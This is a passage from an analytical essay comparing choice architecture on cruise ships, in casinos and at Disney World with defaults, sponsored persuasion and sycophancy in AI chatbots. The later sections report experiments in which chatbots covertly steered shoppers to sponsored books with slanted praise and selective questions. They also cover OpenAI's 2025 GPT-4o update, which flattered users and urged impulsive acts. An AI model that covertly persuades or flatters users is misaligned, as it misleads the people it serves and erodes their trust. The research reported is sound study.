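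Szaszi and colleagues are pessimistic about nudges but make an exception for defaults. The evidence they cite for this exception is the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. Maier and colleagues reached no conclusion about "structure" nudges, the category in which Mertens and colleagues placed defaults along with other rearrangements of options. The average effect for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction, with a range from 0 to 0.43.

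Defaults held up better than nudges in general under one correction for missing studies. Both Szaszi and colleagues and Jachimowicz and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which looks for a lopsided pattern of results and adds the studies that seem to be missing. It cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.08 for nudges in general, but raised it from 0.68 to 0.80 for defaults, because the missing studies appeared to be ones with large effects. The method is not very dependable when results vary as much as these do, so the higher figure shouldn't be taken literally.

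Some support also comes from canteens. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a study of 78 nudges in food service, in which changing the default was the only type that worked. Only 12 of the 78 were default changes, so the result rests on few cases.

Defaults seem to change people's choices often, and by more than most other nudges do. But the 27-point average is a poor guide to any particular setting, because a dozen of the 58 comparisons found no effect or the opposite effect.

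### Gratuities and onboard accounts at sea

Many large cruise lines add a daily gratuity for each passenger to the cabin's bill. A passenger can usually ask the guest services desk to reduce or remove it before the voyage ends. At an assumed 17 dollars a day each, a couple who did nothing would pay 238 dollars for a week.

All three reasons for keeping a default apply to the automatic tip. Changing it means going to the desk and perhaps queueing. The amount looks like official guidance on what a decent person tips. And because the tip is already on the bill, removing it feels like taking money from the person who cleans the cabin, whereas leaving no envelope would only have meant not giving any. The passenger also has to ask another crew member in person.

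Cruise lines generally publish the automatic gratuity and passengers argue about it online, so many have reached the second level of notice and know what the default is for. It probably works on many of them anyway. It also spares passengers from carrying cash or guessing the right amount, and gives the crew a steadier income. A line could achieve the same by including the money in the fare, as some do, but its advertised price would then be higher than its competitors'.

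The cashless account is a default payment method. Passengers typically register a card before or at boarding, then charge purchases in the bars and shops to the account by showing a key card or tapping a wristband. The line charges the balance to the registered card at the end of the voyage. The account steers passengers less strongly than the gratuity does, because they still have to choose each purchase. But it removes the separate act of paying, when a passenger might have noticed how many drinks she had bought. It is hard to establish how much less she would spend with cash, since the ship has no cash bar for comparison.

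### Which model answers

A chatbot product usually contains several AI models, and most users stay with the company's default. The default matters because a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies, tends to do better on hard questions but is slower and costs the company more to run.

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select it from a menu. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a router, software that automatically passed harder questions to a reasoning model. Three days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted usage figures, reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning* (2025). The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay 20 dollars a month, from 7 to 24 percent. On his blog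 the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign of how few people had used the old menu.

The figures probably reflect the change of default, along with other factors. Many people try a new model in its first week out of curiosity, and OpenAI was also raising Plus subscribers' limits on reasoning. Altman didn't separate people the router sent to a reasoning model from those who chose one. Even so, before the change, 93 percent of Plus subscribers didn't use reasoning on a typical day, although they were paying for access to it.

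OpenAI has since rolled back the router in stages. In December 2025 it removed automatic switching for free users and for Go, its cheapest paid plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes this as a saving that the company was betting people wouldn't notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives a kinder explanation, that reasoning models can take minutes and most users don't want to wait. Both explanations could be true.

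In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default on the free and Go plans and added a "Think" button for harder questions, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Luna is the smallest model in its family. OpenAI objected to a report that it was restricting free users to a weaker experience, telling The Decoder that Luna was better than the model it replaced. The Decoder accepted the correction in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, but replied that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models.

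OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that automatic switching ended for Plus and the more expensive Pro plans on 14 September 2026, except for safety purposes. Subscribers now choose how long the model thinks, as they did before GPT-5, but with a simpler control. OpenAI has not released figures like Altman's for the period since, so it is unclear whether use of reasoning has dropped again or people have learned to ask for it.

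The default model also changes for people who never touch the menu. When GPT-6 arrived in October, paying users who had left the menu on "Latest" moved to it automatically, while those who had selected the older GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. That page names GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free users, but the release notes name GPT-6 Luna, so even someone who read both might not know which model was answering. A new default can change a model's manner as well as its accuracy. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in May, was also more personal, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) remarks that this could make people rely on it more while giving it greater access to their lives.

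### Memory, training and advertising

Other defaults determine what data a company keeps and how it may use that data. For ChatGPT's consumer plans, OpenAI's release notes describe the following arrangements, some of which vary by country or plan.

| Setting | What happens if the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Memory | ChatGPT keeps notes on what it judges important and uses them in later chats. |
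| Uploaded files | They stay in the user's library until she deletes them. |
| Temporary chats | ChatGPT neither uses its memories nor adds to them. |
| Device location | ChatGPT does not receive it. |
| Computer History, a log of activity in other programs on a Mac | It stays off. |
| Profile page | It stays private. |

Some of these defaults limit data collection. OpenAI leaves the most intrusive features off, perhaps because users would be angry to discover them running. But opting in to one setting can also turn on another. A user who turns on location sharing just to get the local weather also turns on precise location, which can mean an exact address, and has to switch that off separately.

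ChatGPT now lists the saved memories and past chats it used for a reply under an icon below the text. This should help users notice what the memory setting does, although OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped the reply.

Training is a separate setting. OpenAI has long used consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out. Anthropic used to leave consumers' Claude chats out of training unless they opted in, but in August 2025 it announced new terms under which it would train on chats from the free, Pro and Max plans if the user allowed it. It would also keep those chats for up to five years rather than 30 days. Existing users had to make a choice within weeks to keep using Claude, so in a sense they couldn't just do nothing. But the notice had a large button for accepting the terms and, in smaller type below, a switch for training that was already on,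 so users who pressed the button without changing the switch agreed to training as well as the new terms.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they saw on its platforms. It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first, and said that it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target ads. Users elsewhere could not turn this off, and could avoid it only by not talking to Meta's AI. This makes it more a condition of use than a default, so none of the research on opting out applies to it.

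ChatGPT began showing ads to free and Go users in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, and in the United Kingdom in June. People can change this default too, by paying 20 dollars a month for the Plus plan, which has no ads. OpenAI does not use connected medical records, or any conversation that uses them, for ad targeting or training.

None of these companies appears to publish the share of users who turn off memory or training. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which reports that more than 70 percent of Health users had chosen to let ChatGPT use their medical records whenever relevant, without asking each time. Since September 2026, this has been the default for people who newly connect their records and have left their general permissions alone. ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a friend. OpenAI cites the figure to justify the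 default, which is a better reason than most companies give. But up to 30 percent of users had not chosen this arrangement, and similar people who join now will get it unless they find the setting.

### An illustration with a million users

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million users. Half are happy for the company to train on their chats and half would rather it didn't. One in five of those who dislike the default changes it, and everyone else leaves it alone. So 100,000 people change the setting, whichever default the company chooses.

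| Result | Training on by default | Training off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose chats train the model | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Users who share but would rather not | 400,000 | 0 |
| Users who don't share but would be happy to | 0 | 400,000 |

The company gets nine times as many contributors when training is on by default, although the users and their wishes are identical. It could truthfully announce that 90 percent of its users had left training on, but this would be very weak evidence of what they wanted.

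The result depends heavily on the assumption that one in five people who dislike the default change it. In Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average gap between opt-in and opt-out defaults was 27 percentage points. With that gap, 73 percent of the people who disliked the default would have to change it, and the company would have 635,000 contributors under one default and 365,000 under the other. Even if a company published its opt-out rate, outsiders could not work out the default's effect without also knowing how many users had wanted to opt out.

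### Whether any default can be fair

Defenders of defaults point out that somebody has to choose one, for a chatbot's memory as much as for an office printer. It is therefore unfair to criticise a company merely for setting a default, but the need for one doesn't justify the particular setting chosen, let alone making it tedious to change.

A company can sometimes avoid setting a default by making everyone choose before they can continue, with neither answer selected in advance. This seems better than either default for a few important settings, but fifty such choices would be too tedious, and people would click through without reading. Defaults have the most influence when people hurry in this way.

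One common test of a fair default is whether most well-informed people would choose it, which is roughly how OpenAI defends its health setting. This test measures how many people prefer a setting but not how much it affects them. If 70 percent gain a little convenience and the rest feel exposed, the majority's preference may be the wrong basis for the default.

Another way to choose a default is to compare how easily each mistake can be corrected. In the illustration, either default gives 400,000 people the wrong setting. Those who would have been happy to share can start tomorrow and lose nothing by it. Those who shared against their wishes can stop future training, but the company can't easily remove their chats from a model already trained on them. By this test, training should be off by default. The argument for leaving it on is that, as with organ donation, everyone benefits but hardly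 anyone bothers to contribute. That argument is less persuasive here because the company sells the improved model.

Richard Thaler, the co-author of *Nudge*, set out conditions of his own in the New York Times in 2015. A nudge should be transparent and never misleading, opting out should take as little as one click, and there should be good reason to believe that the person will be better off. A review of the ethics of defaults, *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, likewise treats disclosure of the intent as one of the features that make a default legitimate, and asks whether such changes make it less effective. (Whether disclosure protects the person is a further matter, which experiments have tested.)

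The cruise gratuity is transparent, but the passenger has to go to a desk to change it instead of doing so with a single click. It is also not mainly for her benefit, unless she values not having to think about tips. Some countries restrict preselected extra charges by law, but the cruise line could voluntarily address most of the objection by letting her change the amount in the app that shows her bill.

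## Layout and sales talk: how options are placed and described

A default only works when doing nothing selects an option. Passengers must choose to buy a cocktail, so a cruise line that wants to sell one has to bring them to the bar or have someone recommend the drink.

### The way to dinner

The Saturday Evening Post's *Destination Nowhere* quotes Bob Dickinson, a former Carnival executive, as saying that on a well-designed ship the most convenient way from the cabin to the dining room "should take you past a lounge". He also wanted a highly visible bar by the pool, or even in it. He explained that what passengers spend on board decides how profitable the voyage is.

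A passenger on a seven-night cruise walks past the lounge fourteen times just going to and from dinner. She never has to stop, but the layout steers her if she buys even one drink there that she wouldn't otherwise have bought.

*Managing Onboard Flows*, a trade article in Cruising Journal, advises ship designers to consider how each space diverts, slows or speeds up the people moving through it. It says that bars and boutiques on the main routes can do very well if people still have room to walk past, but that a cruise line that gives too much of the corridor to shops makes the voyage worse and eventually loses money. The article also says that passengers notice crowd management only when it fails and they meet a queue.

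That is close to the popular claim about unaware tourists, and it comes from the industry's side. Most of what passengers fail to notice is harmless, though. Designers mainly want to prevent crushes at the lifts, and they try to make evacuation routes match everyday ones because frightened people go the way they know. Passengers can easily take a bar on the main staircase for part of the service, as visitors can with the flower beds at Disney World.

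A crew can also move people with the timetable. Cruising Journal describes ships that stagger the evening show and the first dinner sitting so that the two crowds don't meet. Scheduling can also bring passengers into the casino. If the show ends at ten and the widest route back to the lifts runs between the slot machines, several hundred people will walk through the casino when they have nothing else to do. A prize draw or slot tournament at that time gives those who don't gamble a reason to stop. Cruise lines do hold such events, but published counts of how many passengers stay to play, or how many would have come anyway, are hard to find.

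Research on ship interiors doesn't show how layout affects sales. *Shipscape influence on the leisure cruise experience* (Kwortnik, 2008) analysed forum posts by 260 cruise customers and found that layout, décor and size affected what the cruise meant to them. But we can't tell from the posts whether these customers would have bought more or fewer drinks on a ship with a different corridor. Dickinson presumably saw sales figures from many ships, so his rule deserves some weight, but it is still trade lore.

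### Mazes and playgrounds

There is better evidence on casinos, partly because their designers disagree. Bill Friedman, a former casino manager, set out thirteen principles in *Designing Casinos to Dominate the Competition* (2000). He wanted low ceilings, gambling machines just inside the door, short maze-like paths between small, crowded areas, and nothing on the walls to distract from the machines. David Kranes, a consultant, had argued in 1995 for the opposite, a "playground" with high ceilings, plenty of space, plants, moving water and an easily understood layout.

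Friedman based his principles on observation. According to Gizmodo's *How Casinos Use Design Psychology to Get You to Gamble*, he judged designs by how much money each casino took and how many gamblers it drew from outside its own hotel. Friedman himself ranked location above design, and a busy casino with a maze may also have a better location, so his comparisons can't isolate the maze's effect.

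Karen Finlay, a marketing researcher at the University of Guelph, tried to isolate the effect of casino design on gamblers by experiment. In 2006, Ontario's lottery corporation refused to let her work inside a casino, so she showed people footage from Las Vegas in a laboratory, according to the University of Guelph's *Casino’s Atmosphere Affects Gamblers’ Behaviour* (2012). She later published three linked studies, under the name Finlay-Gough, in *The Influence of Casino Architecture and Structure on Problem Gambling Behaviour*.

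In the first study, 275 slot-machine players each watched ten one-minute videos of casinos and rated how much they would gamble in each, from 1 ("about what I intended") to 7 ("much more than intended"). Playground casinos averaged 3.35 and maze casinos 2.98, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Players also expected to feel more refreshed in playground casinos. Bright colours raised the intention to overspend, but flashing lights and crowding made no clear difference.

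So the pleasant playground casino looked slightly riskier than the maze, which counts against Friedman's theory. But an earlier experiment seems to have found the reverse. Griffiths's review, *Understanding Gaming Floor Influences on Player Behaviour*, reports that a 2006 study by Finlay and colleagues linked playgrounds to more pleasure and a lower intention to gamble. Finlay-Gough nevertheless calls the later result consistent with previous findings. The studies may have measured slightly different intentions, but the evidence is too inconsistent to show which design makes people gamble more.

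In another of the three studies, 445 people sat inside a chamber that surrounded them with film of a casino. The eighteen versions differed in the main design, the entrance and the images at the edge of view, such as a beach. The images changed gambling intentions only in the playground design, and the effect depended on the viewer's sex and the entrance. Splitting the participants by version and sex left about a dozen people in each group, and patterns in such small groups are often due to chance. Finlay-Gough's conclusion that casino design has high potential for preventing problem gambling is much stronger than these results justify.

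What people say after watching a video can also differ from what they do with their own money. Griffiths describes a 2005 study that compared slot machines in private cubicles with machines in open view. Players' reports suggested that the cubicles encouraged a loss of control, but records of their play did not support this. In 2011 an Ontario racetrack casino finally let Finlay do research there. It hung screens with restful images above four slot machines, and her team monitored about 180 players with wristbands that measured heart rate. The University of Guelph's article describes the method but gives no result.

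A few studies have measured real gambling. In one that Griffiths reviews, researchers put a different pleasant scent in each of two slot-machine areas of a Las Vegas casino for a weekend. People gambled more than on the weekends before and after in one area, but not in the other. Lucas and Kim (2025), in *Slot floor layout strategy*, tested where to put popular machines. Over 120 days, placing popular games in a poor location and weak games in a good one produced 21 percent more theoretical win (the amount a casino can expect to keep from players' bets) than the opposite arrangement, or 18 percent more without one exceptional day. Players apparently sought out the games they liked, while the good location brought the weak games extra customers.

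This is the firmest evidence that a machine's position in a casino affects its revenue, though some of the extra revenue may have come from other machines nearby. The effect depended on how much people already wanted the game, with a good position helping most when few people would seek it out.

Players do notice their surroundings. Finlay-Gough's focus groups remarked on the high ceilings, painted skies and water. One member suspected that casinos put machines with frequent payouts near the entrance to get people playing. Whether or not this was true, the member had noticed the machines and also wondered why they were placed there.

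### An experiment with sponsored books

Designers can use a chatbot, like a corridor, to put products in a convenient spot, but a chatbot can also talk about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effects of placement and talk separately. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive after the study. The software randomly made one in five of the books on display "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and people who ignored the sponsorship would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

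Each participant shopped under one of five conditions:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results, without labels.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time in a row, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- Chat persuasion: the display was the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
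- Labels and a warning: the chatbot still tried to persuade, but participants knew beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed intent: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

Everyone in the chat conditions talked to one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. The models did not differ clearly from each other in any condition.

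Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. Participants also chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed the sponsored books and let everyone choose again. All results below are percentages.

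| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| Chat placement | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 32.4 |
| Labels and a warning | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
| Concealed intent | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 38.2 | 33.0 |

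Out of 1,000 shoppers, 224 would choose a sponsored book from the search page and 612 would choose one from the persuading chatbot, a difference of 388. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about 300 and 475. Only 223 of the 1,000 people using the persuading chatbot would report being steered. Those who noticed usually named the right books, with an average accuracy of 80 percent, so most people's difficulty was in suspecting any steering.

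The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the label and the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a reduction of up to 15 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. Still, more than half of the people who were shown them chose a sponsored book. The low detection score in this condition is harder to interpret, because people who read the labels might reasonably have reported no bias, given that the chatbot had been open about what it was promoting.

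Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still led 183 more shoppers in every 1,000 to a sponsored book than the search page did, and few of them noticed.

### A salesperson more than a corridor

Placement alone had little effect in this experiment. Moving from a search page to a chatbot that listed sponsored books first added 4.4 points, which could be chance. Telling the same chatbot to sell added another 34 points. This suggests that a chatbot influences people more through sales talk than through layout, so an inspector who checked only the order of products on the screen would miss most of the influence.

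The models nearly always described sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language. They were 65 percentage points more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes than they were for other books, and 43 points more likely to credit it with praise that nothing in the catalogue supported. Flatly false claims were rare. The other books got caveats, warnings or a line of bare description. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

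Talking down the unsponsored books seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored ones. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot was less enthusiastic about the others. Salvi and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since the models decided what to say in response to each person, but a causal effect is plausible. If a bookseller describes one thriller for two minutes and says of the next only that it is a bit slow in the middle, the customer hears an honest reservation and trusts him more.

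This also helps to explain why concealment weakened the effect. A chatbot that had to look impartial described the other books properly and tailored its pitch to the reader about half as often. When Salvi and colleagues accounted for such differences in wording, the gap between open and concealed persuasion almost disappeared. The label left the sales talk almost unchanged, and some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

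Placement in chatbots can still matter. All five books were in plain view, so putting one first gave it only a small advantage. The software also chose those five from thousands of titles by how well they matched the request, and sponsors could not buy a place on the list. A real company could sell those places, and the shopping panel that Iannelli and Ai studied suggests that they would be valuable. Chatbot users cannot see the books left off the list, whereas a passenger can walk up another staircase to see what is there.

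The keep-or-cash test can't easily distinguish conviction from indifference. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30 to 39 percent of participants in each condition kept theirs rather than take one dollar, with no clear differences between conditions. Most people evidently didn't want their book much, however they had come to choose it. Salvi and colleagues seem too generous in taking these results as a sign of genuine conviction. They argue that people whom the chatbot had merely pushed into a choice should have been quick to give up the book for the dollar.

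When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, but it is larger as a share of those who had kept the book. After chat persuasion, 26 of them, roughly one in six, gave it up, while 5 people switched the other way. Some may have been reacting to the word "manipulation" in the explanation. The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels and a warning from the start, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

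Participants made a real choice, since they expected to receive the book they picked. (Practical problems later forced the researchers to pay them its price instead.) But little money was at stake, and the whole task took about eleven minutes. People may resist more when they choose a laptop or a pension. After using the same assistant for a year, they may resist more because they have learned its habits, or less because they trust it. Participants also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a real shopper can check. However, the design may understate the effect in one respect, because a real advertiser would try to promote books to the people most likely to enjoy them.

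The main limitation is that the chatbots persuaded because the researchers told them to. The experiment shows what five ordinary models can do when instructed, but it did not measure how often companies give such instructions.

### Steering by the choice of question

A salesperson's choice of questions can also decide a sale. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant, simulated customers and made-up products.

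Take two pairs of headphones that differ in three features, with scores out of ten. Pair A scores 9 for the first feature, say sound, 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life, and costs $103. Pair B scores 4, 10 and 6, and costs $114. One customer cares mostly about sound. She gives it 68 percent of the weight in her decision, comfort 22 percent and battery life 10 percent. Li measures how well a product suits a customer by weighting its scores and subtracting a little for a higher price:

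- Pair A: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76
- Pair B: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11/400 ≈ 0.52

Pair A is clearly better for her. But if the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, she will truthfully answer comfort. Anyone who knows only that will recommend pair B, which is far more comfortable and has the same battery life. She gets no chance to mention sound. A customer who cared most about comfort would give the same answer, so a reader can't tell from the transcript which customer got good advice.

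In Li's test, one AI model asked the question and a separate recommender, which was not told about sponsorship, picked the product. Li compared three sets of instructions over 40 cases. When the questioner was told to ask about a useful trade-off, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. A mild commercial instruction said that the platform would benefit from a particular product but that the questioner should stay helpful. The figure remained 40 percent, and in 39 of the 40 cases the question still covered both of the features that mattered. Telling the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's raised the figure to 70 percent, made the outcome worse for the customer in 12 cases and improved it in none.

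Information about where the platform's money came from did not lead a model to ask slanted questions. It asked them only when instructed to. The slanted questions did not depend on a flaw in the recommender to work, since they misled a simple statistical formula used in its place just as often.

Li also had another AI model check a sample of the slanted conversations. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the customer had said, although five were distinctly poor choices for that customer. When the same model judged whether the question had covered the important trade-off, it failed all 20. Auditors looking for this kind of steering should therefore check what the assistant asks as well as what it recommends.

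The customers and their preferences are invented, and all the product categories follow one template. A real shopper may simply say that she cares about sound. She is less likely to do so when buying something she knows little about, such as a first tent, because she also learns from the assistant's question which features are worth thinking about.

### The same message for everyone, or one for each person

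When Shearing and Stenning visited Disney World in the 1980s, every rider heard the same recording. Disney could steer a crowd, but it could not know details about individual riders, such as whether a father in the queue was tired or had just promised his son a toy.

Disney now knows much more about individuals. *Technofuturism in Play* (2023) describes the MagicBand, a wristband with a radio chip that visitors use to open their hotel room, enter the parks, claim ride reservations and pay. Visitors hold their wrists up to readers marked with a glowing outline of Mickey Mouse. Other sensors detect the bands without any action by the visitor, and some are hard or impossible to see. The bands, cameras and apps let Disney record where people walk, how long they browse in shops, what they buy and which queues they join. According to the chapter, Disney uses the data to predict visitors' behaviour,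 often to influence it, and also to shorten queues.

The chapter is based on Disney's privacy policy, news reports, observation in the parks and 12,506 posts from 112 blogs. These are good sources for what data the company collects, but they can't establish how much more a family spends because of it.

A wristband can record that a woman stood in front of a shop window for four minutes, but not that she was thinking about her sister's illness. People tell chatbots such things unprompted, and a chatbot can use them in its next sentence. The evidence is mixed on whether tailored messages persuade much better than one message for everyone, although access to such personal details suggests they should.

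In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, tailoring was the only form of praise clearly associated with sponsored choices, though this was again just a correlation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an earlier experiment Salvi worked on, had 900 people debate social and political questions with a human or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, its odds of moving the opponent towards its side were 81 percent higher than a human's. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was small and could have been due to chance.

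Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), in which 19 models discussed politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation, however, added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies with facts and evidence, made far more difference.

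The larger study deserves more weight on political opinions. Shopping may be different, because a person's tastes are a good reason to choose one novel over another but have little to do with whether a tax is a good idea. A book recommendation that fits the reader is often better advice. In the book experiment, however, the software picked the sponsored title at random from five that roughly matched the request, and the chatbot then had to find reasons why it suited the reader. Personal information can improve the choice of product or only the sales pitch, and the customer can't easily tell which from the conversation.

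### Which chatbots carry advertising

Advertising gives companies a motive to steer users. Salvi and colleagues note that chatbots are expensive to run and that companies have turned to advertising, which they had earlier called "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". They cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

ChatGPT is the most prominent chatbot with ads, which appear on its free and Go plans. OpenAI published rules for these ads when it announced its first test in January 2026. Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would appear separately from them, clearly labelled. OpenAI would not show conversations to advertisers or sell them users' data. It would keep ads away from users under 18 and from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

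Other companies have made different arrangements. Google has shown ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, since October 2024. That year, Amazon told advertisers that their ads might appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might write accompanying text based on the conversation. Meta uses AI conversations to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its replies. The companies set these rules themselves and can change them.

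In the book experiment, the label had little effect on what people chose, but the instruction to sell had a very large one. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of the answers therefore benefits users much more than its promise to label them. A separate, labelled ad below a neutral answer is closer to chat placement than to chat persuasion. Amazon's arrangement may be closer to persuasion because the assistant may write part of the ad, but how much this resembles a sales pitch depends on instructions Amazon doesn't publish.

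Users would have trouble checking whether a company kept such a promise because, unlike an ad, an instruction to describe a rival's product slightly less favourably would be hidden from them. If Li's result carries over to real shoppers, a promise about the assistant's answers would have to cover its questions too.

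## Friendly service and agreement: how manner builds reliance

A pleasant manner works more slowly than a sales pitch aimed at one purchase, because people go back to whoever treats them well and may come to rely on them. Cruise lines hire staff for this manner and write rules about it. AI companies produced some of it unintentionally by training their models on what users liked.

### Smiling as a job

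The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for paid work that requires people to display particular feelings. Her 1983 study described flight attendants at Delta Air Lines, whose cheerfulness was part of what the airline sold. She distinguished surface acting, in which a worker only displays the emotion, from deep acting, in which she brings herself to feel it. Hochschild thought both could harm workers. Those who identify closely with the job risk burning out, and those who keep their distance may come to see themselves as fakes.

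Tracy (2000), in *Becoming a Character for Commerce*, describes how one cruise line scripted such feelings. She worked for eight months as an assistant cruise director on a ship with 1,600 passengers and 700 crew. Passengers had rated the line's service below its competitors' in surveys, so managers wrote a credo for the crew, which included "We never say no" and "We smile, we are on stage". Stickers inside the cabin and bathroom doors repeated it. Crew had to carry it on a card or wear a matching pin, and supervisors could write up anyone they caught in a passenger area without either. Each crew member had a pocket for the card a few inches from the headboard.

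Passengers helped to enforce the script through comment cards. The cruise director subtracted the negative comments about each staff member from the positive ones and used the result to decide promotions. His deputy began turning cartwheels at all his activities so that passengers would remember to name him. Tracy, who is from Wisconsin, declined a suggestion that she wear a foam cheese on her head, but she cut her hair so that passengers could tell her from the other blonde American.

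Nearly all of this control fell on the crew. The cruise staff worked for five to ten months without a full day off and were on duty for up to 15 hours a day, while passengers enjoyed the smiles for a week or two. When Tracy yawned in the disco at half past eleven, a passenger told her, half joking, that she couldn't do that, and she apologised. A junior colleague kept dancing with a man who was grabbing her because she didn't know what she was allowed to refuse. The cruise director was furious when he heard and said she could have walked off, but he never spoke to the passenger.

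These were among the better jobs on board, since most of the cruise staff had their own cabins and all could eat passengers' food. Dennett (2018), in *Identity Construction in Transient Spaces*, interviewed 20 waiters and front-desk staff from several lines. One reported working at least 70 hours a week, and two waiters said crew paid colleagues to cover their shifts. Parkman (2020), in *How Power and Control Drive Behaviour & Identity Modification*, found that ships' hospitality officers had to manage their feelings and behaviour off duty as well as on. The accounts agree closely, though the samples are small and Dennett recruited through social media because he expected little cooperation from the industry.

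Some crew also came to depend on the ship, which provides meals, a bed and a timetable. One of Dennett's interviewees said long-serving colleagues "can't live on land anymore" and that she was struggling to adapt too.

None of these studies measured whether the friendliness made passengers spend more or book again. But Tracy's duties included strolling around, chatting to passengers and buying them drinks, so the cruise line presumably thought this was worth paying for. Most passengers must know that the crew are paid to smile, which puts them at the second level of notice, but they can still enjoy the smiles.

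### How training makes a chatbot agreeable

A chatbot can be agreeable late at night without any staff on duty. Its manner comes largely from the later stages of training. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The scores can reflect whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it, among other things.

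Suppose a man asks a conversational AI model whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding over an old quarrel. The model could say he had every right to protect his peace of mind, or it could ask how his sister took it. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the flattering answer, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the standard mathematical treatment, training a model fully on these preferences alone multiplies its odds of giving the flattering answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common value in research, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to give each answer half the time would now flatter him 98 times in 100. A mild preference can therefore become a near-constant habit unless something else in the scoring penalises flattery.

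Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

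The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also explained why its checks had failed. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, so the company overruled some expert testers who had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the user figures looked good. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed.

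### How often models side with the user

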